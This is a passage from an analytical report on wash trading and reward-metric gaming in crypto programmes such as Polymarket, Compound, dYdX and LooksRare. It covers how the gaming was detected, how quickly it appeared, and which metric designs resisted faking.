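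Until 2026 Polymarket charged no trading fees, and it did not check identities. It had blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, but anyone could open a second wallet for free.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) describes two wallets, MAY175 and MAY176. One day in November 2024, they passed the same 7,291 "No" shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, at 98.3 cents each. That created about $645,000 of volume from shares worth $7,200. Then a stranger's order matched one of theirs, leaving the pair with an unplanned bet. Such interception was the main risk, and it was small. Together, the 200 wallets with names starting in MAY traded $113 million and lost $57.86.

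That is a cost of about 50 cents per million dollars of volume, so even a small chance of a reward could justify it. If a trader thought there was a 10% chance of a token that would pay $1 per $10,000 traded, his expected reward would be $10 per million dollars, or 20 times the cost.

He also had to guess how Polymarket would measure volume. The site showed the number of shares traded with a dollar sign in front, so a share bought for a tenth of a cent counted as much as one bought for 98 cents. Anyone who expected a reward based on that number had good reason to trade nearly worthless shares. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election became the fifth largest on the site, with 326.5 million shares traded, but the trades were worth only $2.6 million.

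### Scoring a wallet by its trading partners

Sirolly and colleagues start from the observation that wash traders trade mostly with one another, while market makers trade with whoever comes along. Flagging everyone who buys and sells quickly would also catch honest market makers, who do so all day. Searching for closed loops of trades is unreliable too, because strangers sometimes break the loops.

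Each wallet first gets a starting score, s, between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it reduced the position by at least 99.5% from its peak. The program then updates the scores of all wallets together, again and again, with the rule

x_i = ½ × (s_i + Σ b_ij × x_j)

where x_i is wallet i's current score and b_ij is the fraction of its volume that it traded with wallet j. Half the new score comes from the wallet's own behaviour and half from the average score of its partners.

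In an example with five wallets, A and B buy 100 matching Yes and No shares, pass some of them back and forth, and sell everything. C, an honest short-term trader, buys 100 Yes shares while D buys the matching No shares. C later sells her shares to E. D and E hold their shares until the result, so they start at 0, while A, B and C start at 1.

| Round | A and B | C | D and E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
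| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Final | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

In the first round, C's score falls to ½ × (1 + 0) because both her partners had scores of 0. The scores then settle when C's equals ½ × (1 + D's) and D's equals half of C's. With a cut-off of 0.9, the program flags only the trades between A and B. On Polymarket's full records, the scores settled after 12 rounds.

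An occasional interception does little to hide a wash trader. A and B would still score about 0.97 if 5% of their volume went to strangers with a score of 0.3.

The program flags a trade only if both wallets score above a cut-off. For each market, it sets the cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99, at the value where the high-scoring wallets trade least with everyone else. If more than 10% of the volume involving those wallets is with outsiders at every cut-off in that range, the program flags nothing in that market.

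### A quarter of the shares traded

Sirolly and colleagues applied this to every trade from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. The program flagged 24.2% of the 29 billion shares traded. It also flagged 14% of about 1.26 million wallets, meaning that most of their volume was suspicious. Flagged trading began to climb in July 2024, reached nearly 60% of weekly volume in December, and stayed high until late April 2025. It was below 5% in May, then rose to about 20% in early October.

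The results differed greatly by subject.

| Type of market | Share of all volume flagged | Highest weekly share | Week of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 45% | 90% | 21 October 2024 |
| Elections | 17% | 95% | 24 March 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60% | 23 December 2024 |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% | 6 October 2025 |

These differences may have little to do with sports or elections themselves, because a few operators could dominate a whole category. One network of 1,028 wallets traded $407 million, almost entirely in sports markets, and lost $511 overall. The wallets traced back to a single wallet that had handed out about $30,000. In the week of 28 October 2024, the network accounted for 70% of the dollar volume in sports.

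The 24.2% refers to shares, and the figure in dollars was probably much lower. The study ran four narrower tests for patterns such as two wallets trading back and forth or a long chain of wallets passing on the same shares. Together they caught about 14% of shares but only 7% of dollars, because much of the fake trading was in very cheap shares.

Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check the results against, and the authors told Fortune (2025) that their figures were estimates. The figures also depend on the cut-off, since a single cut-off of 0.99 for all markets would flag 18% of volume and one of 0.9 would flag 29.2%.

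Several checks suggest that the program mostly found the right wallets. Even with a cut-off of 0.8, it flagged almost nothing before June 2024, so ordinary trading does not seem to set it off. Of the high-scoring wallets that closed positions, 44% typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones, although the score does not use speed. Many of the flagged wallets were also linked by direct transfers of money. Sirolly and colleagues also tried the older, loop-based method from *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*. Their own method found four fifths of the volume that the older one flagged, but the older one found only about a quarter of the volume that theirs flagged.

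Sirolly and colleagues' program performed worst in the largest markets. It flagged nothing in the main Trump and Harris markets, because no cut-off separated suspicious wallets from the rest well enough. The program failed to measure wash trading there, so its result is not evidence that those markets were free of it. In October 2024, Chaos Labs had concluded that about a third of the volume in the presidential election market was likely wash trading, according to Fortune (2024). Chaos Labs had compared how much high-volume traders bought and sold, and how much they held relative to how much they traded.

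### How traders guessed at the reward

Sirolly and colleagues also used transfers, names and trading partners to identify groups of wallets that probably had a common owner. Some of these groups are below, named mostly after their wallets' display names or habits.

| Group | Wallets | Shares traded | Dollars traded | Profit or loss | Internal volume flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
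| zhongxin | 492 | 517 million | $193 million | −$166 | 99.8% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109 million | $109 million | +$1,347 | 94.4% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 82 million | $79 million | +$1,469 | 8.7% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 933 million | $80 million | −$64,160 | 93.3% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 188 million | $1 million | −$9,873 | 90.9% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21 million | $0.1 million | −$2,419 | 0% |

The operators seem to have expected different airdrop formulas. The zhongxin group's few hundred wallets traded a large dollar volume, which would suit an airdrop proportional to trading. TenChar traded a tiny dollar volume but had 43,011 wallets, at a cost of about 23 cents each. That would suit an airdrop like Uniswap's, which paid $1,200 to every account.

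Some also tried to look like real bettors. In one baseball market, two Fantasy wallets bought 33,970 matching Yes and No shares and held them to the end, so one made a large profit and the other an equal loss. Wallets in this group each gained or lost about $17,000 on average, but the group roughly broke even. The program still detected most of their trades.

The program missed monasa completely. In one market, on whether three particular parties would form the next German government, this wallet started with shares worth about $30. It sold roughly 12,000 of them to three other wallets and bought them back. It did this 280 times, with three new wallets each time, trading 6.7 million shares in total. Monasa kept at least 3,000 shares throughout and sold them to other traders only afterwards, over nine days. Sirolly and colleagues warn that wash traders could evade the program by keeping a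 reserve like this until the market's result, so that they never close a position. If Polymarket used the program to decide who gets an airdrop, farmers would have good reason to try this.

This makes the quiet summer of 2025 hard to interpret. Sirolly and colleagues mention two possibilities, that Polymarket had curbed wash trading or that the traders had learned to leave positions open. Wash traders are unlikely to have used wallets that never sell, because these tie up money until each market ends. When the researchers excluded the volume from such wallets, the remaining share of trading had also fallen, to below its level before the surge. This suggests that wash trading did decline, though some wash traders may still have escaped notice by keeping a reserve.

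The evidence that traders wanted a token is good but circumstantial. The number of new wallets jumped in May 2024 and flagged volume rose from July. The first press report that Polymarket was considering a token, which Fortune attributes to The Information, came in September. The second surge was under way before 24 October 2025, when the company's marketing chief confirmed plans for a token called POLY and an airdrop, according to The Block's *Polymarket CMO confirms POLY token and airdrop plans* (2025). Farmers who had seen other airdrops did not need a news report to start, but the timing does not show that rumours caused the peaks, and no token news explains the drop in spring 2025.

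Traders had other reasons to fake volume. Polymarket's home page lists markets by their volume over the past 24 hours, so wash trades could draw attention to a market. In September 2025 the site also introduced a small volume-based reward for people who create combined bets. But neither reason would require 109,142 wallets, and the hope of a payment per account explains that number much better.

Polymarket said the airdrop would follow the launch of its American app. No report of the token's release had appeared by early December 2026, so people who started farming in mid-2024 had apparently been waiting for more than two years.

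### Lower estimates in 2026

Studies of more recent trading give much smaller numbers. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 markets. In the median market, 0.97% of trading looked like wash trading, and the highest share in any market was 22.2%. The test checks for wallets trading with themselves and similarly simple patterns, and Dubach calls the result a lower bound.

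A median of 1% is consistent with a total of 24%, because a few markets where nearly all the trading is fake can make up a large part of the total without affecting the median. Sirolly and colleagues found flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets, so the median market in their study had none.

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, searched trading records through 28 April 2026 for closed loops of up to five trades. Their median was zero for every type of market. They interpret this as near-complete suppression of wash trading, but the median would probably have been zero even when wash trading was at its height. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their measure against confirmed cases.

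Other researchers still screen for wash trades. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) leaves out purchases by any wallet whose trading is too concentrated on a few partners. It sums the squares of each partner's share of the wallet's volume and excludes the wallet if the total is 0.5 or more. A wallet with two equal partners scores 0.5 and is excluded, but one with three scores 0.33 and stays in, so an operator who trades evenly among four wallets could pass.

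### What the fees changed

Polymarket began charging takers a fee in crypto markets in January 2026, in selected sports markets in February, and in markets on most other subjects on 30 March. In principle, this should have made wash trading much more expensive. Even a 0.1% fee would have cost the zhongxin group $193,000 on its $193 million of trades, instead of the $166 it lost. But from February Polymarket also paid rebates to makers, so a trader on both sides of a trade could get part of the fee back, as on dYdX.

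The fees started at different times in different markets, so Qin and Yang could compare markets that had them with markets that did not yet. They found that fees reduced the share of wash trading by 0.036 percentage points. The effect is in the expected direction, and the trend before the fees was stable, which makes the result more credible. But the effect is tiny, and the study could easily have missed a larger one.

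Its main sample leaves out short-term bets on whether a coin's price will go up or down, and linked markets in which only one of several outcomes can happen, such as those on who will win an election. The estimate is also an average over individual markets, most of which had no detectable wash trading to begin with, so a collapse in wash trading in a few heavily faked markets would barely change it. The last fees took effect only four weeks before the records end, and the monthly data appear to treat all of March as a month with fees.

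Polymarket also introduced the fees first in its crypto markets, where Sirolly and colleagues had found the least wash trading. Their data end three months before the first fee. Running their program on data from the months before and after that fee would be a much better test.

Total trading grew despite the fees. After removing records duplicated by Polymarket's order routing, Qin and Yang count $15 billion of volume in the first four months of 2026, compared with $9.7 billion in all of 2025. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that daily trading in the up-or-down crypto bets grew from a few million dollars in October 2025 to between $30 million and $40 million by March. New five-minute bets, introduced in February, account for part of that growth. If most of Polymarket's volume in late 2025 had come from people trading with themselves for free, the fees would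 probably have reduced it noticeably.

The change also made trading more expensive for honest traders. Qin and Yang estimate that the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.8 cents per share, although they warn that their statistics overstate the precision of this estimate.

### Aster and the ratio of volume to open interest

Anyone can look up who traded with whom on Polymarket, but Aster, a derivatives exchange, offered no such record. Aster launched a token in September 2025 and kept awarding points for trading, and users expected those points to convert into more tokens. By early October it was reporting daily volume of $60 billion or more, several times that of Hyperliquid, the previous leader among exchanges of this type.

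DefiLlama then removed Aster's volume from its site. Its founder had noticed that trading volume in some of Aster's markets had a correlation close to 1 with volume in the same markets on Binance, the largest centralised exchange. Hyperliquid's volume followed Binance's much less closely. DefiLlama also wanted to see who was placing and filling the orders on Aster, but Aster did not make that information available.

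Some correlation is normal, since the same news makes people trade everywhere. But a correlation of 0.99 means that only 2% of the variation in Aster's volume was unrelated to Binance's. An exchange with its own customers and its own points deadlines should show more independent movement. One explanation is a program that copied a fraction of Binance's trades by trading between its own accounts. Trading firms that hedge every Aster trade on Binance could also produce this correlation, and so could an exchange that made up its figures.

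DefiLlama therefore had good grounds for saying it could not verify the volume, but it had not shown that the trades were fake or, if they were, who was behind them. It relisted Aster later in October, with a gap in the data, and DefiLlama's founder said he still could not verify the numbers.

Open interest offers a cross-check that needs no information about individual traders. Sirolly and colleagues recommend it over volume because traders can't inflate it without limit by reusing the same money. On Polymarket, $1,000 can produce millions of dollars of volume in a day but can support only $1,000 of open interest. dYdX had included open interest in its reward formula for a similar reason. When many new wallets joined Polymarket after the 2024 election, open interest did not rise to match. Markets with a high ratio of volume to open interest also tended to have more flagged trading.

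The ratio also says how long people hold their positions. Every position needs one trade to open it and another to close it, so if open interest is steady, the average position lasts

2 × open interest / daily volume

days. On dYdX in October 2021, with $1.3 billion of open interest and $3.1 billion of daily volume, this comes to about 20 hours. At the same pace, $60 billion of daily volume would require about $25 billion of open interest. Aster reported only a few billion, which implies that its average position lasted a few hours at most.

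Hyperliquid's daily volume that autumn was roughly equal to its open interest, so its average position lasted about two days. Lighter, a newer rival where traders were also collecting points ahead of a token, had daily volume several times its open interest. The two exchanges where people were trading for points therefore had higher ratios of volume to open interest. That fits with farming, but ordinary short-term trading could also explain it, as on dYdX Chain.

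Open interest is also easier to fake on these exchanges than on Polymarket, because traders put up only part of a position's value. Someone who took both sides of a $10 million position on Polymarket would have to put up the full $10 million and leave it there for as long as he wanted to keep open interest inflated.

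## How fast gaming appeared

Traders on LooksRare were faking volume within a day of its launch, and those on Polymarket started more than a year before the company promised them anything. The table gives dates for seven programmes. "Ledger" means that researchers used transaction records to establish that gaming was under way by that date. "Noticed" means only that somebody spotted it then, so it may have begun earlier.

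| Programme | Rewards began | First documented gaming | Lag | Largest share of the metric affected | Operator's first repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compound | 15 June 2020 | 15 June 2020 (farmer's own post) | Same day | 69% of loans, June 2021 | June 2020 |
| Curve (votes) | August 2020 | September 2021 (vote market opened) | 13 months at most | Not measured | November 2021, for one pool |
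| Aave | 26 April 2021 | By 6 May 2021 (ledger) | 10 days at most | 57% of loans, May 2021 | None found; first rule change 24 August 2021 |
| dYdX | 3 August 2021 | 29 August 2021 (noticed) | 26 days at most | Not published | By 3 September 2021 |
| LooksRare | 10 January 2022 | 11 January 2022 (ledger) | 1 day at most | 98% of volume | No dated repair |
| Arbitrum airdrop | 2023, for activity up to 6 February | June 2022 (ledger) | At least 7 months before the cut-off | 24% of recipient addresses | 2023, before payment |
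| Polymarket | None yet; airdrop confirmed 24 October 2025 | July 2024 (ledger) | About 15 months before confirmation | Nearly 60% of weekly volume, December 2024 | April 2023, a block on self-trades |

Uniswap, SushiSwap and the Arbitrum grants are left out because their depositors mostly supplied real liquidity, as is Aster because nobody has shown that its volume was fake.

The dYdX date is the least informative. One trader's wash trading was too large to overlook by 29 August, but the dYdX Foundation did not publish when each of the 80 addresses it later excluded had started. On Polymarket, flagged trading began to climb in July 2024, but the first press report came out three to four months later, on 30 October (Schwartz, 2024, *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*).

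Ledger dates have problems too, because a transaction doesn't record its purpose. Chen and colleagues, who dated the LooksRare peak, had to leave one collection, OG:Crystal, out of their timeline. Its pictures change each time somebody buys them, so owners traded them back and forth to improve the artwork. The collection had 9,412 wash trading events, compared with 99 for the next highest.

### Three different delays

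Accounts of these programmes often confuse the time until somebody first games the metric, the time until gaming makes up most of what the metric counts, and the time until the operator responds.

The first of these can depend on one person. In Compound's case, the co-founder of Instadapp posted a message mentioning a "maximum $COMP mining recipe" at 8:57 on the evening of launch day. The Defiant reproduced the message. He had time to prepare because Compound's rule had been public since 28 May. The lag is 18 days if counted from that date, instead of zero.

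Wash trades made up 85% of volume on LooksRare over the marketplace's first nine days, according to *A Game of NFTs*. At the peak that January, they made up more than 80% of volume across all NFT marketplaces on Ethereum, Alsie L. reports.

Park and Stinner found that yield-seekers' share of Aave's loans peaked about four weeks after liquidity mining launched, on 24 May 2021, when they held 57% of loans and 32% of deposits. On Compound, their share of loans peaked more than a year after launch, on 24 June 2021, when they held 69% of loans and 44% of deposits. However, this measure is mostly limited to stablecoins. By Perez and colleagues' broader count, loopers already held about half of Compound's deposits in early September 2020. Flagged trading on Polymarket took about five months to peak. Nothing published suggests that wash trading ever made up most of dYdX's volume.

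Operators' response times varied even more. Within days of the launch, Compound's newsletter mentioned a "brand new" proposal to adjust the USDT market, and a new reward rule took effect on 2 July, 17 days after the launch. Park and Stinner date the end of interest-based rewards to a vote on 26 December 2020, which would make the delay 194 days. The July date is almost certainly right, because BAT deposits fell by more than half on 2 July and were down more than 90% by that Sunday, according to CoinDesk (2020).

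Aave's token holders first changed the reward rule after 120 days. The new rule sent roughly 85% of the rewards to stablecoin pools, where yield-seekers kept nearly all their money, so it's hard to call the change a fix. dYdX responded within five days of noticing the problem. Cho and colleagues give no dates for LooksRare's attempts to discourage wash trading.

Polymarket blocked self-trades 15 months before the surge, but the block did not prevent it. Operators also learned from earlier programmes. Chaos Labs had a detection system ready for the first season of dYdX Chain's points programme.

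### Why some programmes were gamed sooner

One possible explanation is the size of the reward relative to the cost of faking. Rough estimates are possible for three programmes:

- **Compound.** In the first week, USDT users received nearly 80% of the 2,880 COMP paid out each day, on about $100 million of deposits and $65 million of loans. At the launch-day price of around $60, a dollar deposited and borrowed back would earn about 64 cents a year. It cost 6 cents in interest, so the reward was nearly 11 times the cost.
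- **LooksRare.** With an $11 million daily pool and about $16 million of honest trade, the first fake dollar of volume would earn about 69 cents and cost 2 cents in fees, a ratio of about 34.
- **dYdX.** If the token was worth $10 and honest traders paid $10 million in fees, each dollar of fees would earn about $4 in tokens.

dYdX had both the lowest ratio and the longest lag of the three, as this explanation predicts. But faking was profitable from the first hour in all three cases, so the ratio does not explain why anyone would wait. Uncertainty might. dYdX's traders could not transfer their tokens until 8 September, so anyone who wash traded in August was paying fees for something without a market price. At least 80 addresses did so anyway.

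The size of the reward better explains how much volume people fake. Wash traders knew the technique before LooksRare opened. *A Game of NFTs* found 9,407 wash trading operations on OpenSea, which paid no rewards, with an average volume of about $7,500. The 534 operations on LooksRare averaged $6.2 million, more than 800 times as much.

Rarible is worth comparing with LooksRare because it used the same reward formula, but *A Game of NFTs* probably greatly underestimates Rarible's wash trading. The study classed only 2.6% of Rarible's volume, or $1.2 million, as wash trading, yet it credits the wash traders with $3.3 million of profit from rewards. Either it counted some rewards twice or it missed many fake trades by the same accounts. Delphi Digital, as noted earlier, thought that most of Rarible's volume in late 2020 was fake.

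Automation may also help explain how quickly gaming appeared. Instadapp's tool used a flash loan to build a whole looped position in one transaction, so users no longer had to deposit and borrow several times by hand. Park and Stinner also report that the median yield aggregator address made 35 transactions on Compound, compared with one for the median user.

People still had to decide what the programs would do. At a typical aggregator, contributors propose a strategy, others review it, and token holders vote on it before any money moves. Compound gave most of its rewards to stablecoin pools from January 2021, but the stablecoin share of aggregators' holdings on Compound rose gradually and approached 100% two years later. Automation let a few operators loop very large sums, but it doesn't seem to have determined when looping began.

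The lags did not shorten in later programmes, although they should have if traders mainly copied strategies from earlier ones. Compound was the first of the seven, and somebody gamed it on the first day. Copying helps explain the two cases, Arbitrum and Polymarket, in which gaming came before any promise of rewards, because farmers there had already seen Uniswap and others reward past users.

The remaining explanation is how easily specialists could enter. Most of these programmes let anyone with a wallet take part, so they differ little in this respect. Curve is the main exception, because smart contracts needed approval to lock CRV. A large market in votes developed only after Convex launched in May 2021 and Votium opened that September. The 13-month lag is an upper limit, because sponsors could have paid voters privately before then, but it still suggests that people needed time to build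 a way around the restriction.

dYdX offers a second, weaker comparison. In the first month, anyone could earn trading rewards, but only five market makers earned anything from the separate pool for offers, partly because they needed at least 5% of maker volume to qualify. The first detailed study of market makers collecting rewards for distant offers appeared in 2022. The two pools also had different formulas, and five professional firms are easier to watch than 20,000 traders.

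Seven cases are too few to separate four explanations that overlap this much. Still, gaming can evidently start on the first day, even without an earlier programme to copy, if the rule is public, faking is profitable and anyone can enter. Gaming took much longer to appear at Curve, where one of those conditions was missing.

### Learning and arrival

Where gaming appeared quickly, a programme's users may have learned fast how to exploit it, or people who already knew how may have arrived when the rewards began. Addresses alone don't show which happened, because an experienced farmer can open a new one for each programme.

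On Aave, the arrival of yield-seekers is the much more likely explanation. Their share of the protocol rose from 0.2% to 30% in ten days, and the same kind of looping had already been going on at Compound for ten months.

Compound's first week was more mixed. By the time of its newsletter, about 22,400 addresses had earned COMP. Sui, in an analysis published by the software company Consensys, found that new users peaked at 1,319 a day on 21 June. A full week at that rate would have added about 9,200, so most of the early recipients must have been existing users, who earned COMP just by leaving their deposits in place. Only about 2,500 addresses had any loans, which limits how many could have been looping.

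Much of the new money came from elsewhere. On 18 June, the crypto lender Nexo deposited 22 million USDT, according to a post reproduced by The Defiant. Compound's whole USDT market held just under $100 million at about that time. Nexo may not have looped its deposit, but as a lender it already understood how lending works.

The evidence of adaptation is clearer after Compound changed its rules. When token holders made USDT less attractive, farmers moved to BAT. BAT deposits rose from $1.9 million to $238 million in the week to 25 June, according to CoinDesk (2020). Deposits of another minor coin, ZRX, rose from $5.6 million to $41 million. After the second rule change, farmers moved to DAI within a day.

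Compound users had fairly little to learn each time the best coin changed. The method stayed the same, and Compound published a table of how much COMP each market was earning. Traders on dYdX may have learned something harder, which was how to avoid detection. The number of addresses excluded for wash trading fell from 80 in the first month to 22 in the second, and the dYdX Foundation reported none between late November 2022 and mid-January 2023. Wash traders may instead have given up by then.

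Small groups seem to have done much of the wash trading. In *A Game of NFTs*, 27% of the accounts involved in wash trading took part in 73% of the operations. Three quarters of these repeat wash traders dealt only with one another, which suggests that many were the same few people using several accounts. Chen and colleagues identified frequent wash trading pairs that made up 0.082% of all addresses. Leaving out their trades lowered the value of back-and-forth wash trading by a third.

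Learning within a programme therefore explains how gaming continued after repairs better than how it began. An operator who watches only existing users during a trial may see little gaming, then face a very different group once the reward is large enough to attract specialists.

### Beyond the famous cases

The table includes only programmes in which somebody documented gaming, which makes the typical lag look too short. Suppose ten programmes run for a year each. Traders game five of them, after 1, 2, 7, 90 and 200 days, and never game the other five. A table of documented cases would show a median lag of 7 days, although six of the ten programmes went at least 200 days without gaming. Late detection, by contrast, makes lags look longer than they were, and undetected gaming is missing from the table.

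Park and Stinner's study of Compound and Aave is less selective, because it includes every sizeable change in rewards outside Compound's first weeks, whether or not it caused a scandal. The amount of yield-seeking in a pool had a correlation with its rewards of 0.98 on Compound and 0.91 on Aave. These correlations and yield-seekers' quick withdrawals after cuts suggest that fast reactions were normal on both protocols. But these were the two largest lending protocols, and smaller ones may have attracted less attention.

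In Nansen's study of farms copied from SushiSwap, users who joined on launch day left much sooner than others, as one would expect if they were specialists seeking the richest rewards. Only about 11 addresses entered at least six farms early, but this count would exclude any specialist who used a new address for each farm.

This sample is selective too, because it covers only roughly the busiest 7% of the contracts Nansen found. It leaves out farms that attracted almost nobody, which may never have been worth gaming. The study measured how quickly people came and went, so it can't show how long it took anyone to fake a deposit.

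## Which metric designs held up

In this comparison, a metric held up if it kept tracking its goal while the project paid rewards based on it, and if the project gained more from those rewards than it spent on them.

A programme can lose money even when its metrics reflect real activity. Arbitrum's grants to exchanges mostly brought in real deposits, but the STIP as a whole earned about 18 cents of extra revenue per dollar spent. Blockworks quotes an assessment that an upgrade had also lowered Arbitrum's margin on each transaction, so rewards alone don't explain the poor return.

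The result also depends on which benefit one measures. By ARDC's estimates, a dollar of rewards added $12 of deposits at Balancer and $2 at Trader Joe. But OpenBlock Labs' *STIP round 1 efficacy analysis* found that Trader Joe gained $7.46 a year in fees for each ARB token it claimed, compared with $1.25 at Balancer. The fee figures are annual rates at the end of a boom, so they are probably too high for both exchanges.

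### Nine designs, from cheapest to fake to most expensive

The table ranks the designs by what an agent must spend or put at risk to earn a given reward dishonestly. Accounts and votes can't be measured in a common unit, so the order is approximate and neighbouring rows could swap places.

| Rewarded metric | Cost of faking | Verdict | Supporting case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account counts | Transaction fees, sometimes cents per account | Failed | Arbitrum's airdrop: about 24% of recipient addresses were Sybils, even after filtering |
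| Raw volume | A trading fee, from nothing to about 2% | Failed | LooksRare: up to 98% of volume was fake |
| Interest-weighted borrowing | The pool's cut of the interest | Failed | Compound: BAT deposits fell by over 90% within days of the rule change |
| Gross deposits | In lending, the gap between two interest rates; on exchanges, no direct method | Failed in lending, tracked real liquidity on exchanges | Compound's DAI pool was up to 64% phantom; Uniswap's deposits served traders |
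| Deposits over time | The same, for the whole period | Stops brief visits, otherwise unproven | Arbitrum's DRIP |
| Quotes others can trade against | The risk that a stranger accepts | Mostly real, but often not where traders needed them | Blur's bids, dYdX's market makers |
| Open interest | Collateral on both sides while the position is open | Hard to fake, benefit unclear | dYdX's first formula |
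| Fees paid, with a capped rebate | At least a tenth of the net fee, after the reward | Safe from self-trading, but a weak subsidy | dYdX Chain |
| Locked votes | Tokens locked for up to four years | Genuine votes, but a poor guide to useful pools | Curve: votes followed bribes almost exactly |

Account counts have the same problem outside crypto. PayPal disclosed 4.5 million accounts that it believed people had created illegitimately as it used more incentive campaigns, according to *Platform Building with Fake Users*.

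Basing rewards on balances over time counters farmers who arrive for the most lucrative day and then leave. DRIP averaged loans over two weeks. *Gasp* (Vozarik, Nowakowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exchange whose rewards rise towards a cap the longer a deposit stays. But neither rule would stop someone from borrowing back their own deposit and leaving the loop in place for months.

Quotes can be genuine and still add very little liquidity. *On Liquidity Mining for Uniswap v3* gives an example in which a project splits its reward equally between two price ranges, and one provider has put all his coins in the first. A second provider can then collect the whole reward for the empty range with a tiny deposit. Anyone can trade against that deposit, but it will hardly reduce slippage.

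Locked votes, at the bottom of the table, still did badly because sponsors could rent the votes for a fortnight, even though nobody can fake a four-year lock. If a metric is hard to fake, a high score shows that somebody supplied what it measures, but the project may still have chosen the wrong thing to measure.

### A reward that self-traders cannot farm is only a discount

dYdX Chain's rule paid back at most 90% of the net fee on a trade, so a self-trader always lost money. An honest trader also always paid something. The rule could therefore make dYdX almost free, but it could not pay anyone to use it.

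This matters most for a new exchange, where thin markets mean worse prices. Suppose a trader pays a rival $250 in fees per $1 million traded, and worse prices on the new exchange would cost her $100. If the new exchange refunds nearly all its fees, she saves almost $150 by moving. But if worse prices would cost her $400, even free trading leaves her $150 worse off. To attract her, the exchange has to refund all her fees and pay her more than $150 on top. A self-trader doesn't lose money to worse prices, because he trades with himself, so he would keep that payment as profit.

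When a market is so thin that people won't trade there even without fees, any reward per trade large enough to attract them is also profitable for people who trade with themselves. dYdX's sponsors faced this problem at launch and again in October 2025, and both times they offered more than a fee discount.

Fee discounts can still be useful. dYdX's *Annual Report 2025* says fee-free periods in its bitcoin and Solana markets raised total trading volume to two or three times its mid-year level, although other market conditions could have contributed. According to ARDC, about a quarter of the STIP money went to fee rebates. A separate ARDC study used synthetic controls to examine seven exchanges for perpetual contracts, and found that rebates seemed to raise volume more than game-like contests did.

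*Platform Building with Fake Users* explains the limit in terms of demand. Rewarding ordinary use lowers the price of the same product, while rewarding liquidity can improve the product for everyone. A project that needs more than a discount therefore has reason to pay for deposits or quotes, which other people can use.

### Paying for one task when several matter

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers who earn bonuses for their pupils' test scores. A bonus may make a teacher work harder on basic skills, but she may take the time from creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover. In their model, an agent divides his effort between a measured task, 1, and an unmeasured task, 2. The best bonus per unit of the measured task is

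α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more of each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ is the rate at which doing more of one raises the cost of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the random error in the measurement. A ledger records deposits and trades exactly, so σ² is zero and the formula shortens to

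α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The best reward for a unit of measured work is therefore its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

Suppose an exchange rewards market makers for the size of their offers but can't measure how steady they will be in a crash. An extra unit of offers is worth $10 to the exchange, and a unit of steadiness is worth $8. If makers give up half a unit of steadiness for each extra unit of offers, the best reward is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = $6 per unit of offers. If they give up two units, the result is 10 − 8 × 2 = −$6, so the exchange should pay nothing. This trade-off fits the behavior of dYdX's market makers, who supplied large offers far from the market price when the exchange wanted them nearby.

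Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes that agents do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, as a teacher who enjoys teaching would. A yield farmer who comes only for the tokens has no such work to neglect. They cover this case in a footnote, noting that manipulation of the measure can play the same role in the model as random error.

Suppose a useful unit is worth $10 to the project, and useful and fake units both become steadily more expensive as an agent produces more of them. Suppose also that the agent produces k fake units for each useful one, whatever the reward per unit. The reward that maximizes the project's benefit minus the agent's costs is then 10 / (1 + k) dollars per unit.

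| Fake units per useful unit (k) | Best reward per unit | Fake share of the metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10 | 0% |
| 0.25 | $8 | 20% |
| 1 | $5 | 50% |
| 9 | $1 | 90% |

The fake share depends only on k, so a smaller reward reduces the waste but doesn't make the metric more accurate. The best reward for the project alone would be half as large, because the project can't charge agents an entry fee to recover what it pays for fake units.

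On LooksRare, faking a dollar of volume cost 2 cents, no matter how much a trader had already faked. Any fixed reward above that cost would attract unlimited faking, as with fixed airdrop payments. The best fixed reward for volume is therefore slightly less than the fee, and dYdX Chain set its reward at that level.

### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The paper treats this as a game. A jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to those it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. A contestant with characteristics x then changes them to whichever y gives the largest value of

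f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Acceptance raises f by 2, so he makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The jury's best defence is to raise the bar by as much as contestants can profitably climb.

Suppose a project wants to give a $50 airdrop to people who would have made at least 10 transactions anyway. If each extra transaction costs $2, a user will add up to 24 to qualify, so the project should require 34. Someone with 10 then adds 24 for $48, while someone with 9 would need 25, which would cost the full $50, and doesn't bother. The rule picks the right people, but some of them spend nearly the whole reward on pointless transactions.

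It also depends on everyone having the same costs. A farmer whose program makes transactions for 10 cents each could add 499 of them, so a higher threshold would exclude honest users before it stopped him. Arbitrum's smallest airdrop payment was worth about $860 on launch day, and the relevant criterion was more than ten transactions. At an assumed 20 cents per transaction, someone could have added more than 4,000 to qualify and still made a profit.

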